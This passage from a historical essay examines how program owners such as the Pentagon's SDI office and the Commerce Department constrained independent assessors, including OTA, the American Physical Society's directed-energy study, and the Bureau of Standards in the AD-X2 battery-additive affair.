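Warner also proposed that the board approve every publication, that OTA print an agency's comments as an appendix when it relied on that agency's information, and that contracts on controversial subjects include more than one viewpoint. These changes would have answered several of the complaints and limited OTA's freedom only slightly. Another of his proposals would have let each study's advisory panel veto all or part of a report it considered biased or inaccurate. If the panel included supporters of the program, that rule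 might have let them control publication.

OTA published the full assessment, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies*, in September 1985. Its 21-member panel included Carter and Richard Garwin, a physicist and prominent critic of SDI. Other members were Seitz, who had signed the letter against Carter's paper; the strategist Colin Gray, who favored missile defense; and executives from companies that built missiles and spacecraft. Warner had complained in November 1984 that critics outnumbered sympathizers on this panel by about four to one, though he allowed that OTA might be moving toward a better balance. A full assessment would have had a panel even without the quarrel over Carter's paper, but the quarrel may have influenced who was on it.

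The tone was also different. OTA wrote that it wanted to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate, and it presented the supporters' and skeptics' reasoning side by side. It concluded that protecting the whole population against a determined Soviet attack did not appear to be a goal of SDI. The administration hoped instead that defenses would become cheaper than the missiles needed to overwhelm them, and that this would lead the Soviet Union to negotiate. Carter had also noticed that the program's goal was unclear. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, had said on television in March 1983 that the system should be "thoroughly reliable and total," but his department later described the aim as deterring war. Carter's conclusion still held, but the change of aim made it less damaging to the program, because officials could now agree that a perfect shield was out of reach and carry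 on.

### The 1988 findings

Congress soon wanted a more technical answer, and in a funding law for fiscal 1986 it ordered OTA to produce a classified study of SDI and an unclassified version. OTA had to assess whether the system was feasible and whether it could survive a first strike by an enemy with comparable technology. An accompanying report included a question about software. Two senators had requested the consultant's paper in 1984, but the new study was required by law.

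It also involved the program's owner, the SDIO, more closely in the work. The panel for OTA's *SDI* (1988) included Gerold Yonas, who had been the SDIO's chief scientist, and David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from an SDIO advisory group because he thought nobody could write trustworthy software for the system. The SDIO's serving chief scientist attended as an observer. Panel member O'Dean Judd of Los Alamos later took over that post. The SDIO also provided comments and information on the final drafts. OTA stated that it alone was responsible for the conclusions.

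By this time the SDIO planned to deploy a defense in three phases. In the first, orbiting interceptors would collide with missiles during and just after boost, and ground-based rockets would hit warheads in space. OTA acknowledged impressive technical achievements and noted that the program had received only a fraction of the money that Fletcher's team had thought necessary. It found that the United States might be able to deploy the first phase between 1995 and 2000, but only with extraordinarily fast research and production. Depending on how the Soviet Union responded, such a system might destroy anywhere from a few attacking warheads to "a modest fraction" of them. OTA expected that it would take several more years of research just to learn whether the beam weapons planned for later were feasible.

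OTA's findings on whether the system could survive an attack were more troubling for the program. The Soviet Union could probably adapt existing missiles to carry nuclear weapons against the American satellites by the mid-1990s. Large numbers of these weapons would threaten to severely degrade the first two phases. OTA reported the SDIO's reply that adequate protective measures could meet the threat. It also found that neither the SDIO nor its contractors had seriously studied what would happen if both countries had comparable defenses in space, a question very close to the one Congress had written into the law.

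OTA stated its most political finding as a condition. It wrote that a rational government would have to hold at least one of three views to commit to the first phase before anyone had shown that the later phases would work. The government could believe that the remaining technical problems would be solved, accept a temporary defense that would weaken as Soviet missiles improved, or expect to persuade the Soviet Union to cut its missiles and rely more on defense. OTA thus told legislators what they would be relying on if they made that commitment, but did not recommend whether to make it. Carter could have stated his conclusion about national policy the same way.

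The software finding caused the most public trouble. On April 24, 1988, before OTA released its report, the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* repeated a Washington Post story that the system would likely "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time the country used it. OTA had written of a "significant probability" of such a failure. On May 5 the Post printed a joint letter from Gibbons and Lt. Gen. James Abrahamson, the SDIO's director, pointing out that a significant probability of failure did not mean that failure was likely.

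The Heritage Foundation took the correction further in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988). It argued that OTA had really meant that failure was theoretically possible but the chances were "remote." That is too generous to the program. An event with a significant probability may not be likely, but in ordinary English it isn't remote either. In the foreword to its report, OTA called dependable software a "formidable challenge" because nobody could test it realistically before it was used in a nuclear war.

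### The three missing chapters

OTA delivered the classified version to Congress at the end of August 1987, but the public version did not appear until May 1988. In the preface, OTA complained that "the wheels of bureaucracy" at the Defense Department had turned very slowly, if at all. Progress came only after the SDIO stepped in at the end of November. Its staff helped OTA revise the whole text, and by the end of March they had a complete version that both thought contained nothing classified. The Defense Department agreed to release all of it except the last three chapters.

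Those chapters dealt with the ways an enemy might defeat the system, including attacks on its satellites. OTA said they were general and left out detail that would help an adversary. In its published protest, it argued that potential enemies already had the information, and that withholding it "stifles rational public debate in the United States" about whether to go ahead. OTA also printed the missing chapters' tables of contents at the back of the volume and summarized their main conclusions in the first chapter.

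The SDIO knew the technology in detail and had the most to lose from the chapters, yet it had agreed to let the public read them. That makes it less likely that the department was protecting a genuine secret, though another part of the department may have worried about information that the SDIO did not handle.

OTA limited the damage, consistent with the theory of disclosure, by telling readers that material was missing, what it covered and what OTA had concluded. The department therefore could not hide the adverse findings, but it did remove the analysis behind them. A skeptical reader could check each step of Carter's satellite analysis but had to trust OTA's conclusion about whether a defense in space would survive an attack.

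### Which powers the program owner had

The Pentagon had little influence over who ran OTA. Gibbons turned down its request to withdraw the paper and was still director four years later. His own board was a greater threat to him. Stevens had warned him before the paper appeared, and Hatch, another Republican member, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate whether Sharfman and Carter had disclosed secrets. The board could have asked for an FBI investigation but had not done so by November 1984. It may be hard to get a board split evenly between the parties to act against its own staff, though Warner mentions no vote that would show this.

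Congress did not immediately cut OTA's budget either. The office received $14.65 million for fiscal 1984 and, according to Warner, $15.55 million for fiscal 1985. Warner nevertheless reminded the office that it depended on the goodwill of Congress, which could abolish it. Congress stopped funding OTA 11 years later.

OTA kept surprisingly good access to classified information. In September 1984, three months after Taft's letter, CIA officers briefed Sharfman and two colleagues on Soviet strategic defenses. The CIA's *Request from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* (1984), an internal memorandum, records that the briefing was classified top secret with an additional codeword restriction. OTA had a legal right to information, but the agencies may have cooperated as much out of habit or goodwill. Nobody seems to have refused OTA outright, so these events do not show how much the law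 would have helped if someone had.

The Pentagon's main power was over publication, and it grew between 1984 and 1988. In 1984 Taft could only ask OTA to withdraw a paper that was already public. In 1988 OTA waited for clearance, and the department could hold back whatever it chose. The formal security procedures that critics demanded after Carter's paper were reasonable, and a study based on secret material would have needed some kind of clearance anyway. But nobody outside the Defense Department could overrule its decision on the chapters, or at least OTA found no one who would.

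It is harder to say whether the broader panels made OTA more credible to supporters of SDI, but the Heritage Foundation's two papers offer a small clue. In 1984 Warner attacked the author, the reviewers and the office's motives. In 1988 the foundation instead blamed the press for misreading OTA and argued that the report actually supported its own side, which suggests that it saw some value in OTA's work. Abrahamson's decision to sign a letter with Gibbons also suggests that the SDIO thought it could work with OTA.

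Too much else had changed to credit the panels. The 1988 report was more cautious than Carter's paper, and Congress had mandated it. OTA was also less alone in its doubts. The week the software story broke, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that a Pentagon panel had urged the defense secretary to cut the first phase back sharply, to ground-based rockets alone. A supporter who took OTA's doubts more seriously that spring may have done so because of the Pentagon's own advisers.

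## Assessment from outside government: the physicists' studies of missile defense

The American Physical Society (APS), the professional society of US physicists, belonged to its 38,000 members, so the government could not dismiss its experts or cut their budget. OTA had no such protection, because it belonged to Congress, which could abolish it. But much of the information needed to assess SDI was secret, and the APS had no legal right to see it.

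### How the physicists got in

The society's elected council authorized a study of laser and particle-beam weapons in November 1983, eight months after President Reagan's speech, because physicists disagreed widely about the program. The next month Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wrote to endorse the idea. According to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* (1987), he thought an independent study could help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims." He seems to have expected that physicists who studied the program closely would come to support it.

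DeLauer also asked the group to stay away from policy, which he said could detract from its technical credibility. He, the president's science adviser George Keyworth and Abrahamson of the SDIO all asked the group to cover only beam weapons, as the council had already planned. This kept the members within their expertise, but it later left the study open to criticism, because while the study was under way the SDIO decided that its first defenses would use interceptors that collide with missiles, which the physicists had not examined.

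Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had shared a Nobel Prize for laser research, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser, led a group of 15. Five members worked for the armed forces or at laboratories with large defense programs, including Petras Avizonis, technical director of the Air Force Weapons Laboratory's laser division. Theories of expert advice predict that an adverse finding will be most persuasive when it comes from people like him, who have little to gain from it.

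The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation each gave the study $200,000, and the society paid the rest. Keyworth had offered to look for federal money, but the study received none.

All the members held security clearances. They received secret briefings and visited restricted laboratories, and in return they agreed to let the Defense Department review their draft. A separate committee of six, led by George Pake, a vice president of Xerox, reviewed the work for the council. Pake told the council that because the group had seen classified information, it knew that nothing hidden from the public would overturn its basic conclusions. Outside assessors can rarely give that assurance, and CBO could not give it about Golden Dome.

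The society therefore held three of the five powers over an assessor: appointment, money and the final decision to publish. The Pentagon controlled access and had a say in the draft.

### Gaps of a hundred to a million

Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues estimated in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (1987) that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defense. They found too little information to decide whether such improvements were possible, and thought it would take a decade or more of intensive research to find out, even in the best circumstances. The Scientist's *APS* (1987) summarized the gaps as factors of 100 to 1 million or more. The table shows some of these gaps as the group first published them.

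| Weapon | Best performance so far | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride chemical laser | More than 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times |
| Neutral particle beam | High enough particle energy, but a hundredth of the current | About 100 times |
| Excimer laser | 10 kilojoules in one pulse | At least 10,000 times |
| Iodine chemical laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times |
| Free-electron laser (near-infrared) | Peak power of about 1 megawatt | 100,000 to 1 million times |

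The excimer laser shows where such a number comes from. It fires short pulses of ultraviolet light, which a gas such as a mixture of krypton and fluorine gives off after a jolt of electricity. The laser would sit on the ground and send each pulse up to a relay mirror in orbit, which would pass it to another mirror within range of the missile. The pulse would break the missile by the force of its blow, and the energy required is

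pulse energy = energy needed per cm² × area of the spot × allowance for losses

Bloembergen and Patel later estimated that at least 25 megajoules would have to reach the missile. That is 5 kilojoules on every square centimeter of a spot with a radius of about 40 cm, or 5,000 cm². The air and the mirrors would waste about three-quarters of the energy on the way, so the allowance for losses is 4:

5 kilojoules × 5,000 × 4 = 100,000 kilojoules, or 100 megajoules

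The laser would need to deliver 100 megajoules per pulse, ten thousand times the 10 kilojoules that the best existing laser produced. Engineers might combine many smaller lasers, but the technique for merging their beams would have to handle at least 100 times more power than anyone had demonstrated. To destroy many missiles, the laser should also fire ten times a second, which would take an average power of a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear plant generates.

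The group also considered how the Soviet Union could respond. Its existing missiles could release half a million or more warheads and decoys, so a defense that stopped 80 percent of the missiles during boost would still face 100,000 objects in space. A Soviet beam weapon too weak to destroy missiles might still destroy the defense's satellites, which travel in known orbits and carry delicate mirrors. The group called the survival of those satellites "highly questionable."

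Unlike Carter, the group gave no verdict on a near-perfect shield. Patel told reporters that the group had not said whether the system would work "because we don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means."

The members interpreted their report differently. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), a collection of reactions to the study, includes a newspaper interview in which Avizonis said that no basic science ruled the weapons out. He called the ten-year figure a sweeping generalization and said that the group had not examined the question in any great detail. The SDIO made the same complaint, which was fair because readers could compare the gaps with laboratory results but had to take the ten-year figure on trust.

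Even so, some of the study's critics accepted its timetable. In a Heritage Foundation paper, *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, Holmes (1987) objected that the timetable was not new, because scientists in the program had long said that some beam weapons would take at least ten years to develop.

### Seven months of security review

On September 25, 1986, the group sent Abrahamson a draft of more than 800 pages that it believed contained nothing secret. In December the SDIO replied that it considered about half of the draft classified. The two sides met just before Christmas and went through the text paragraph by paragraph. The group then rewrote the disputed passages, often replacing them with its own calculations or references to published work.

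At the end of January an SDIO official expected to release the report in a couple of weeks. Instead it went to lawyers and classification officers at the SDIO, the State and Energy departments, the three armed services and the office of the secretary of defense. One member of the group blamed much of the delay on the chore of reading 800 pages.

Others suspected a political motive for the delay. In Yoo's *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report*, anonymous members said that the defense secretary's office was holding the report back because Congress was deciding how much to give SDI. An SDIO spokesman denied it. Physics Today's *SDI attempts to zap APS directed-energy weapons report* (1987) gives some support to the members' suspicion. It found that several agencies thought it politically unwise to release the report during budget season, although only two offices opposed publication. Abrahamson,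 who ran the program under study, insisted throughout that the government should release it.

On March 21, 1987, Patel received a version with so many cuts that he and his colleagues refused it. They and Pake's committee considered the missing parts crucial to the report's integrity. Patel negotiated with the SDIO and the defense secretary's office, which restored some of the material. The SDIO cleared the report on April 10 after a few last changes, and the society released it on April 23.

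Pake's committee called the remaining deletions "small but significant." The deletions mostly concerned ways the Soviet Union might defeat the defense, the same subject as the three chapters that OTA lost a year later. The physicists did better than OTA because they kept a chapter on whether the system could survive an attack. They may have had more leverage because senior officials had invited the study, and its disappearance would have been hard to explain. But they still needed Abrahamson's cooperation, which no law required.

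The delay also let the SDIO argue that the report was out of date. In a statement issued before the society's news conference, it called the report a "snapshot in time" and said that some technologies had since improved by several orders of magnitude. One example it gave was a brighter source of electrons for the free-electron laser. Andrew Sessler, a member of the group, replied that this was only one component, and "an important step, but still a small step."

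Still, the SDIO accepted most of the study. It praised the technical chapters as objective and independent, although it called the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic." Louis Marquet, its deputy director for technology, told reporters that the two sides had given each other A's. Marquet had reason to dislike the report, so his praise is good evidence that the group had earned the program's respect. He also emphasized that the study had found nothing in the program that broke the laws of physics. That conclusion was much easier for a program owner to accept than a decade's delay.

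### Wood and Canavan's attack

On May 19, Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, who both worked on missile-defense research, presented their objections to a group of House Republicans. They said the report contained errors of factors of 10 to 100, all of which made a defense look harder than it was. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society who then chaired SDI's scientific advisory committee, told the same meeting that the report was unworthy of serious consideration. He compared the society's journals to German physics journals under the Nazis.

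The claim that all the errors counted against SDI was potentially the most damaging, because it suggested bias. If ten honest mistakes are each equally likely to help or hurt SDI, all ten will hurt it only about one time in a thousand. But that reasoning holds only if someone searches equally hard for both kinds of mistake, and Wood and Canavan had no reason to look for mistakes that favored the program. Bloembergen and Patel later said that many scientists, including some who worked on SDI, thought the report was too optimistic.

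The society responded in writing in June on ten technical points. In November, Canavan and the two chairmen debated all ten in print in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), with Canavan arguing first on each point and the chairmen replying.

**The power of chemical lasers.** The report's first conclusion stated that the best chemical laser produced more than 200 kilowatts, a hundredth of the 20 megawatts needed, but a later chapter said a chemical laser had exceeded one megawatt. Canavan was right about this contradiction, and the physicists corrected the gap from a factor of 100 to a factor of 20.

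Wood and Canavan implied that the authors had chosen the lower figure to mislead reporters, who would read only the summary. In fact, the SDIO had changed the correct figure in an early draft during the security review. It relented after the magazine Aviation Week published the true power. The authors then corrected the chapter but carelessly forgot to correct the conclusion, even though the figure was one of their most prominent. The authors also pointed out that the megawatt laser's design could not be scaled up much further, so a useful weapon would need a different design.

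**The energy of excimer lasers.** Wood and Canavan also said that the report's own formulas required an excimer laser of 6 megawatts, not a gigawatt, an error by a factor of 160. The factor has two parts. Canavan assumed a spot on the missile with a radius of 10 cm, which has a sixteenth of the area that the physicists' figures imply. He also divided the work among ten lasers, while they gave it all to one:

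16 × 10 = 160

The tenfold part was a design choice. Canavan's ten lasers would need 60 megawatts in total, and because of cloud cover the country would have to build five to seven ground-based lasers for each one it could count on in battle. According to Canavan, the SDIO told a House hearing in September that a single laser did not have to engage every missile. Bloembergen and Patel replied that the SDIO's own planners had already rejected using many small ground-based lasers.

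The size of the spot mattered more. Canavan had taken his figure of 10 cm from an equation in the report, but Bloembergen and Patel explained that the equation gave the smallest spot for which a simplified formula holds in a laboratory test. It did not predict how tightly a beam could focus on a missile in space. Their argument on this point was clearly stronger. Their own estimate of 30 cm to 1 meter was harder to check. Under the rule Carter used for the spread of a laser beam, perfect optics and a 5-meter mirror would produce a krypton fluoride spot only 12 cm across at 2,000 km. The physicists' larger spot therefore depended on how much the atmosphere and the relay mirrors would blur the beam, which nobody had measured at such powers. Patel had also given a different defense in June, saying that the disputed passage was about X-rays and that the group should have labeled it more clearly.

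Even if Canavan was right about the spot, the weapon would still have needed about 6 megajoules per pulse, some 600 times more than any existing excimer laser had produced.

Bloembergen and Patel wrote at the end of the debate that the two sides agreed on the basic physics and the equations, and differed only over the values to put into them. Wood and Canavan had conceded in their May statement that the report's decade-long time scales did not surprise people in the field. The Heritage Foundation's *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* (1987) nevertheless relayed their charges as a "damning indictment" and called on the society to withdraw the report. Four weeks earlier Holmes, who wrote both of the foundation's papers, had called the report "basically good physics--as far as it goes."

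### Whether the critics had a fair hearing

Wood and Canavan had a stronger case about procedure. They noted that the physicists, unlike GAO, had asked the agency under study only for a security review, not for technical comments to print with the report. They also complained that the society had not sent the report to anonymous referees, and that at least four of Pake's six reviewers opposed SDI or had private doubts about it. Although his name was on the statement, Canavan later distanced himself from its personal charges, telling Physics Today that there was "no cabal" and that the fault lay in the group's math.

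The society could easily have requested technical comments. The SDIO had the draft for more than six months, and one of its laser specialists might have noticed that the first conclusion contradicted a later chapter. Printed comments would also have made it harder for critics to say that the society had silenced them.

Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb and a prominent supporter of SDI, made that accusation in September 1987, saying that the society had refused a request from technical people working on SDI to publish their arguments with the report. Bloembergen replied in *Letters* that these people had always been free to submit manuscripts and that Teller had unjustly damaged the society's reputation.

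They were describing different things. Seitz had asked the editor of Reviews of Modern Physics, the society's journal that was to print the report, about publishing a critique at the same time, and came away thinking this was unlikely. Being free to submit a paper later is worth less than simultaneous publication, because most readers will have formed an opinion by then. But Teller was wrong to treat this as suppression of free speech. Canavan's laboratory published his 70-page critique within weeks, members of Congress circulated his arguments, and Physics Today gave him equal space two months after Teller spoke.

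### The council's own statement

On April 24, the day after the report came out, the society's council issued a statement on SDI that summarized the group's findings and added the council's own concerns. The council wrote that even a few warheads that got through would cause unprecedented suffering, and that an effective defense was probably decades away, if it ever came. It said that SDI should not control American security planning or arms negotiations, and that there should be "no early commitment" to deploying any SDI components.

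The council said these concerns went beyond the study, but it put them on the same page as the group's findings, and 14 of the report's 17 named authors objected. In *The APS Council and the DEW study*, an open letter signed by both chairmen, Avizonis, Bloembergen and colleagues (1987) protested against being included in statements "on matters neither we nor they studied."

Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist, made a similar argument in a letter printed beside theirs. He had led the society's study of radioactive releases from reactor accidents, and the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had asked him four times whether to change emergency planning rules. Each time, Wilson replied that the group had deliberately given no opinion. He then waited six months before stating any views on nuclear power that were not in the study.

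Val Fitch, the society's president, answered that the council had discussed a statement for more than two years and had always decided to wait for the study. The council met infrequently, and one of its meetings happened to come just after the Pentagon cleared the report. He had seen only one mention of the statement in the press. But he conceded that the council might have done better not to restate the group's findings, and that the timing may have helped people who wanted to discredit the report. Some scientists had assumed that the council's views followed from the study. They drafted a letter asking Fitch which of the council's conclusions rested on physics and engineering and which on the members' opinions as citizens.

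The council's weakest point was its advice on deployment. An early SDI deployment would have used interceptors that destroy their targets by colliding with them, which the study did not cover, so Wood and Canavan could argue with some justification that the council's advice had no technical study to support it. This gave SDI supporters who already wondered whether the society was neutral a reason to think it wasn't.

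It is much less clear that the statement damaged the study. In his first paper, dated April 24, the same day as the statement, Holmes did not mention the council but already accused the group of going beyond its evidence. In his second paper, in May, he used the statement against the report and was far harsher, but by then he also had Wood and Canavan's list of errors. The SDIO discussed the council's position separately from the technical chapters, which it still called valuable. Wilson knew people in Washington who had paid attention to the report and ignored the statement.

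The statement probably hurt the society's reputation more than the study's. Readers who wanted the physics could separate the study from the statement, and it helped that the protesters included weapons-laboratory scientists. A parent body that wants to advocate could reduce the risk by waiting several months, as Wilson did, and leaving the study's findings out of its statement. Experimenters have since tested more directly how advocacy affects trust in scientists.

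### A later study without secret briefings

The society published another missile defense study in 2003, on stopping missiles while their engines are still firing. Frederick Lamb of the University of Illinois, who co-chaired the study, believes it drew skeptical attention to systems that the government later canceled, though he is not a neutral judge of its influence. He also led a broader study, which the society released in early 2022 and revised in February 2025.

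An American Physical Society study group asked whether the United States could stop one North Korean intercontinental missile, or ten launched in rapid succession, at any time in the next 15 years. The group assumed that North Korea would use decoys and other countermeasures, but would not use maneuvering warheads or put several warheads on one missile. It did not consider how much the United States should spend on missile defense or whether an imperfect defense might help deter an attack. Its members included physicists from Los Alamos and Livermore, but one of the co-chairs, Laura Grego, was from the Union of Concerned Scientists. Critics had objected to Carter's ties with the same organization in 1984.

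The group found that the United States had spent about $400 billion on missile defense, in 2020 dollars, without showing that any system worked against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles. *Physicists Argue US ICBM Defenses are Unreliable* (Thomas 2022) gives the main technical reasons. The ground-based interceptors and the newer ones then planned might offer some defense against a few missiles with simple countermeasures, but the group expected North Korea to be capable of a more demanding attack. It considered boost-phase interceptors impractical and airborne lasers technically out of reach.

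Lamb's group had no classified briefings and, apart from new work on the boost phase, did little technical analysis of its own. When someone at a webinar pointed out that the Missile Defense Agency had dismissed earlier outside studies for lacking classified information, Lamb replied that his group had drawn on a 2012 National Academies study whose authors had access to such information, and on reports by GAO and the Pentagon's own testing office. This partly answers the objection, because the agency cannot call its own department's testers outsiders. But the National Academies study was ten years old when his group's report came out, and Lamb could not assure people, as Pake had, that no classified information would change the conclusions.

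The group used only open sources, which spared it the kind of security review that had delayed its predecessors, but it still made mistakes. The New York Times' *Physics Body Concedes Mistakes in Study of Missile Defense* (2022) reported that in September 2022, seven months after the study's release, the society admitted errors that had downplayed the effectiveness of a new plan for shooting down missiles. These errors also made defense look harder than it was, which gave supporters of missile defense some reason to repeat Wood and Canavan's old complaint. The society did not publish its revised edition until February 2025, though in 1987 it had taken only three months to correct the chemical-laser figure.

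When the news site Breaking Defense asked the Missile Defense Agency about the study in 2022, a spokesperson cited successes in recent tests under "operationally realistic scenarios." The group had disputed that description. The tests used easy decoys and had never involved more than one attacking missile at a time.

By the time the revised edition appeared, President Trump had ordered the far more ambitious Golden Dome. In May 2025 he announced an initial $25 billion for it (Moric 2025, *Dome of Delusion*). An American defense that cannot reliably stop ten North Korean missiles has little chance against hundreds of more advanced Russian ones. A supporter of the plan could still object that the physicists had studied a different problem, but that objection is weaker now than it was when Seitz's allies raised it as the SDIO turned to colliding interceptors.

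Eight days after Trump's announcement, co-chair James Wells presented the findings at a seminar in Vienna, described in VCDNP's *Strategic Missile Defence* (2025). VCDNP works on disarmament and nonproliferation, so its audience probably needed little persuading. In 1987, by contrast, Marquet discussed the physicists' work at a Pentagon news conference, after his own organization had briefed them and spent months going through their draft.

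## Assessors inside the executive branch: three cases from 1953 to 2025

The administration can fire experts who work inside the executive branch, which it could not do to OTA's staff or the physicists. But these experts often see more of the program than outsiders do, and its supporters should find it harder to attribute a colleague's warning to hostility. The cases of a battery additive, a supersonic airliner and two generations of missile defense show how much those advantages helped.

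### The Bureau of Standards and the battery additive

The National Bureau of Standards, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's center for testing frontier AI. The Bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer in Oakland, California, began selling a powder called AD-X2 that he said could revive dead car batteries. The Bureau's chemists found that it was mainly magnesium and sodium sulfates, like many of the additives they had already rejected. The fullest account of what followed is NIST's own history, *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, which is sympathetic to the agency.

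Many of Ritchie's customers sincerely believed that the powder worked, and the Bureau's scientists thought they knew why. When a battery stands discharged, hard crystals of lead sulfate grow on its plates and make it hard to recharge. Slow charging can often bring it back. Martin (2025), a historian of science, explains that the directions for AD-X2 told users to clean the battery posts, top up the fluid and charge slowly, so a careful user might well have revived the battery without the powder. The customers had not compared treated batteries with untreated ones, which was the only way to settle the question.

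By early 1952, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024), 29 members of Congress had contacted the Bureau about AD-X2. Allen Astin, who had recently become acting director, agreed to test it once more, using a procedure Ritchie supplied. The staff treated half the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which ones. A panel that included Ritchie's people then examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell which plates came from treated batteries.

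Astin had written before the test that he would expect Ritchie to accept the result, but Ritchie complained that the Bureau had broken his rules. He had wanted the staff to replace some acid with water whenever the density of a battery's fluid rose above 1.280 times that of water. Adding the powder raised the density slightly, so his rule could have made the staff dilute the treated batteries but not the untreated ones. Astin thought they had agreed on a limit of 1.325, with the same treatment for every battery on a charging line. Nobody had written this down, and Ritchie used that to reject the whole test.

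In December 1952 the staff of the Senate's small-business committee announced that tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had vindicated AD-X2. Their press release left out one MIT scientist's comment that he could not connect the effects he saw with any benefit in normal use. The MIT team had used very weak acid, like that in a nearly flat battery. The Bureau repeated the tests and confirmed one of the eight findings, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles as they charged. The leader of the MIT tests later told the committee that they supported no definite conclusion about the product's commercial value, but this statement came too late to counter the announcement.

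### How Astin lost his job and got it back

On February 24, 1953, the Post Office, relying on the Bureau's evidence, began returning Ritchie's mail to senders marked "Fraudulent." President Eisenhower had been in office for five weeks. His commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had helped run a company that used AD-X2 and liked it, and he saw Ritchie as a small businessman whom the government was treating unfairly. At Weeks's request, the postmaster general suspended the order after three days. Weeks's assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, then stopped the Bureau from giving the public any information on battery additives, and on March 24 he asked Astin to resign.

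Weeks told the Senate committee a week later that the Bureau had not been "sufficiently objective," because its scientists discounted "the play of the market place." He also worried, more reasonably, that a bad result from the Bureau could lead other agencies to block a company's mail or advertising, and that a small firm had little hope of fighting back. That worry is a good reason to allow an appeal or use a second laboratory, but not to dismiss the director.

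No law prevented Weeks from forcing Astin out, because the director served at the pleasure of the president and lacked the job protection of ordinary civil servants. Only custom protected Astin, since no earlier administration had asked a director to resign when it took office. That custom was weaker than it looked, because political attacks had driven out his predecessor, Edward Condon, in 1951.

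Scientists protested at once. Enrico Fermi, president of the American Physical Society, took a call about Astin on the day the news broke, and the society's leaders soon warned that the affair would make it harder to recruit scientists into government. As many as 400 Bureau employees threatened to leave. The head of the Bureau's weapons divisions wrote that losing staff in one area alone would set back the country's multibillion-dollar guided missile program.

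Weeks also needed the scientists' help. He had promised the Senate that he would get the best brains he could to examine the Bureau, and he wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests. The Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused to organize that review unless Astin stayed on for the time being. Weeks gave in on April 17, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect. In August he reinstated Astin permanently, after the Bureau's Visiting Committee, a panel of outside scientists established by law, unanimously urged him to. According to Martin, some members of the panel had at first considered using the uproar to install a director they liked better.

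Weeks reinstated Astin two months before the Academy's committee reported on October 30, so its review came too late to save him, though people often remember it as having done so. The committee called the Bureau's tests "excellent," as Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported, and found the evidence adequate to support the Bureau's view that AD-X2 was without merit. Astin kept his job because dismissing him had become too damaging for Weeks, and the argument about batteries was still unsettled at the time.

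Many who had doubted the Bureau's findings continued to doubt them. The week Astin got his job back, the Post Office canceled its fraud order against Ritchie, citing conflicting scientific testimony. Senator Edward Thye, the committee's chairman, told Astin that he would like to have him as a friend but remained skeptical of his conclusions. In 1955 an examiner at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, decided that users' testimony counterbalanced the scientific evidence, and the commission dropped its case the next year.

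The Bureau was almost certainly right. In July 1953 its staff put the additive in three battery cells in the laboratory's own power supply and left three others untreated. After ten and a half years of ordinary service, the treated cells held on average 3.5 percent as much charge as the untreated ones. Six cells are a small sample, but this was the kind of field trial Ritchie's supporters had said the Bureau should run.

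Weeks retreated, but the Bureau's work on additives stayed restricted. A Commerce Department official had told the Bureau to burn its pamphlet, and the two sides agreed to lock the copies away instead. As far as the agency's historians could determine, nobody ever lifted the ban. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), dated two days before Astin's resignation was to take effect, is marked "administratively restricted" and carries a notice approving its public release in October 2015. Because of the secrecy, motorists who wrote to the Bureau in the spring of 1953 got a form letter, but the findings still became public when Astin described the tests at the Senate's hearings that June.

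The Bureau also lost some of what had protected it. A second committee, which reviewed all of the Bureau's work, praised it but recommended moving the weapons projects to the military. About 2,000 people left in September 1953, including the missile engineers whose threat to resign had worried Washington. Any later director in Astin's position would have had less leverage.

### The president's scientists and the supersonic airliner

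A month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, Eisenhower gave a group of outside scientists direct access to the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). According to *Advice and Dissent* (1974), by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, the committee was meant to provide independent advice that could counterbalance the sometimes self-serving recommendations of government agencies. Its members advised in confidence, and this worked well as long as presidents wanted to hear the advice. Both Eisenhower and Kennedy declined to deploy a missile defense after their scientists told them the technology was inadequate.

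In 1963 Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic airliner. He named three dangers that might justify changing or ending the project: unsolvable technical problems, poor economics, and sonic booms that disturbed the public too much. By 1969 there were serious signs of all three. The plane's design weight had grown from 350,000 pounds to 750,000. Its expected boom while accelerating had reached 3.5 pounds per square foot, and Kennedy's proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 to thunder or an explosion at close range.

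President Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office. Officials from several departments wrote highly unfavorable reports. A panel of outside experts under Richard Garwin, the physicist who later advised OTA on missile defense, went further and recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support. That September, Nixon decided to continue the program, and the White House tried to keep both reviews confidential.

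Henry Reuss, a Democratic representative from Wisconsin, got the officials' reports released, but they made almost no difference at first. Primack and von Hippel recount in *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of their book, that Congress approved the money in 1969 by about the same lopsided margin as before. Publishing an adverse finding was not enough when the plane's chief defenders in the Senate were the two powerful members from Washington State, where Boeing was going to build it.

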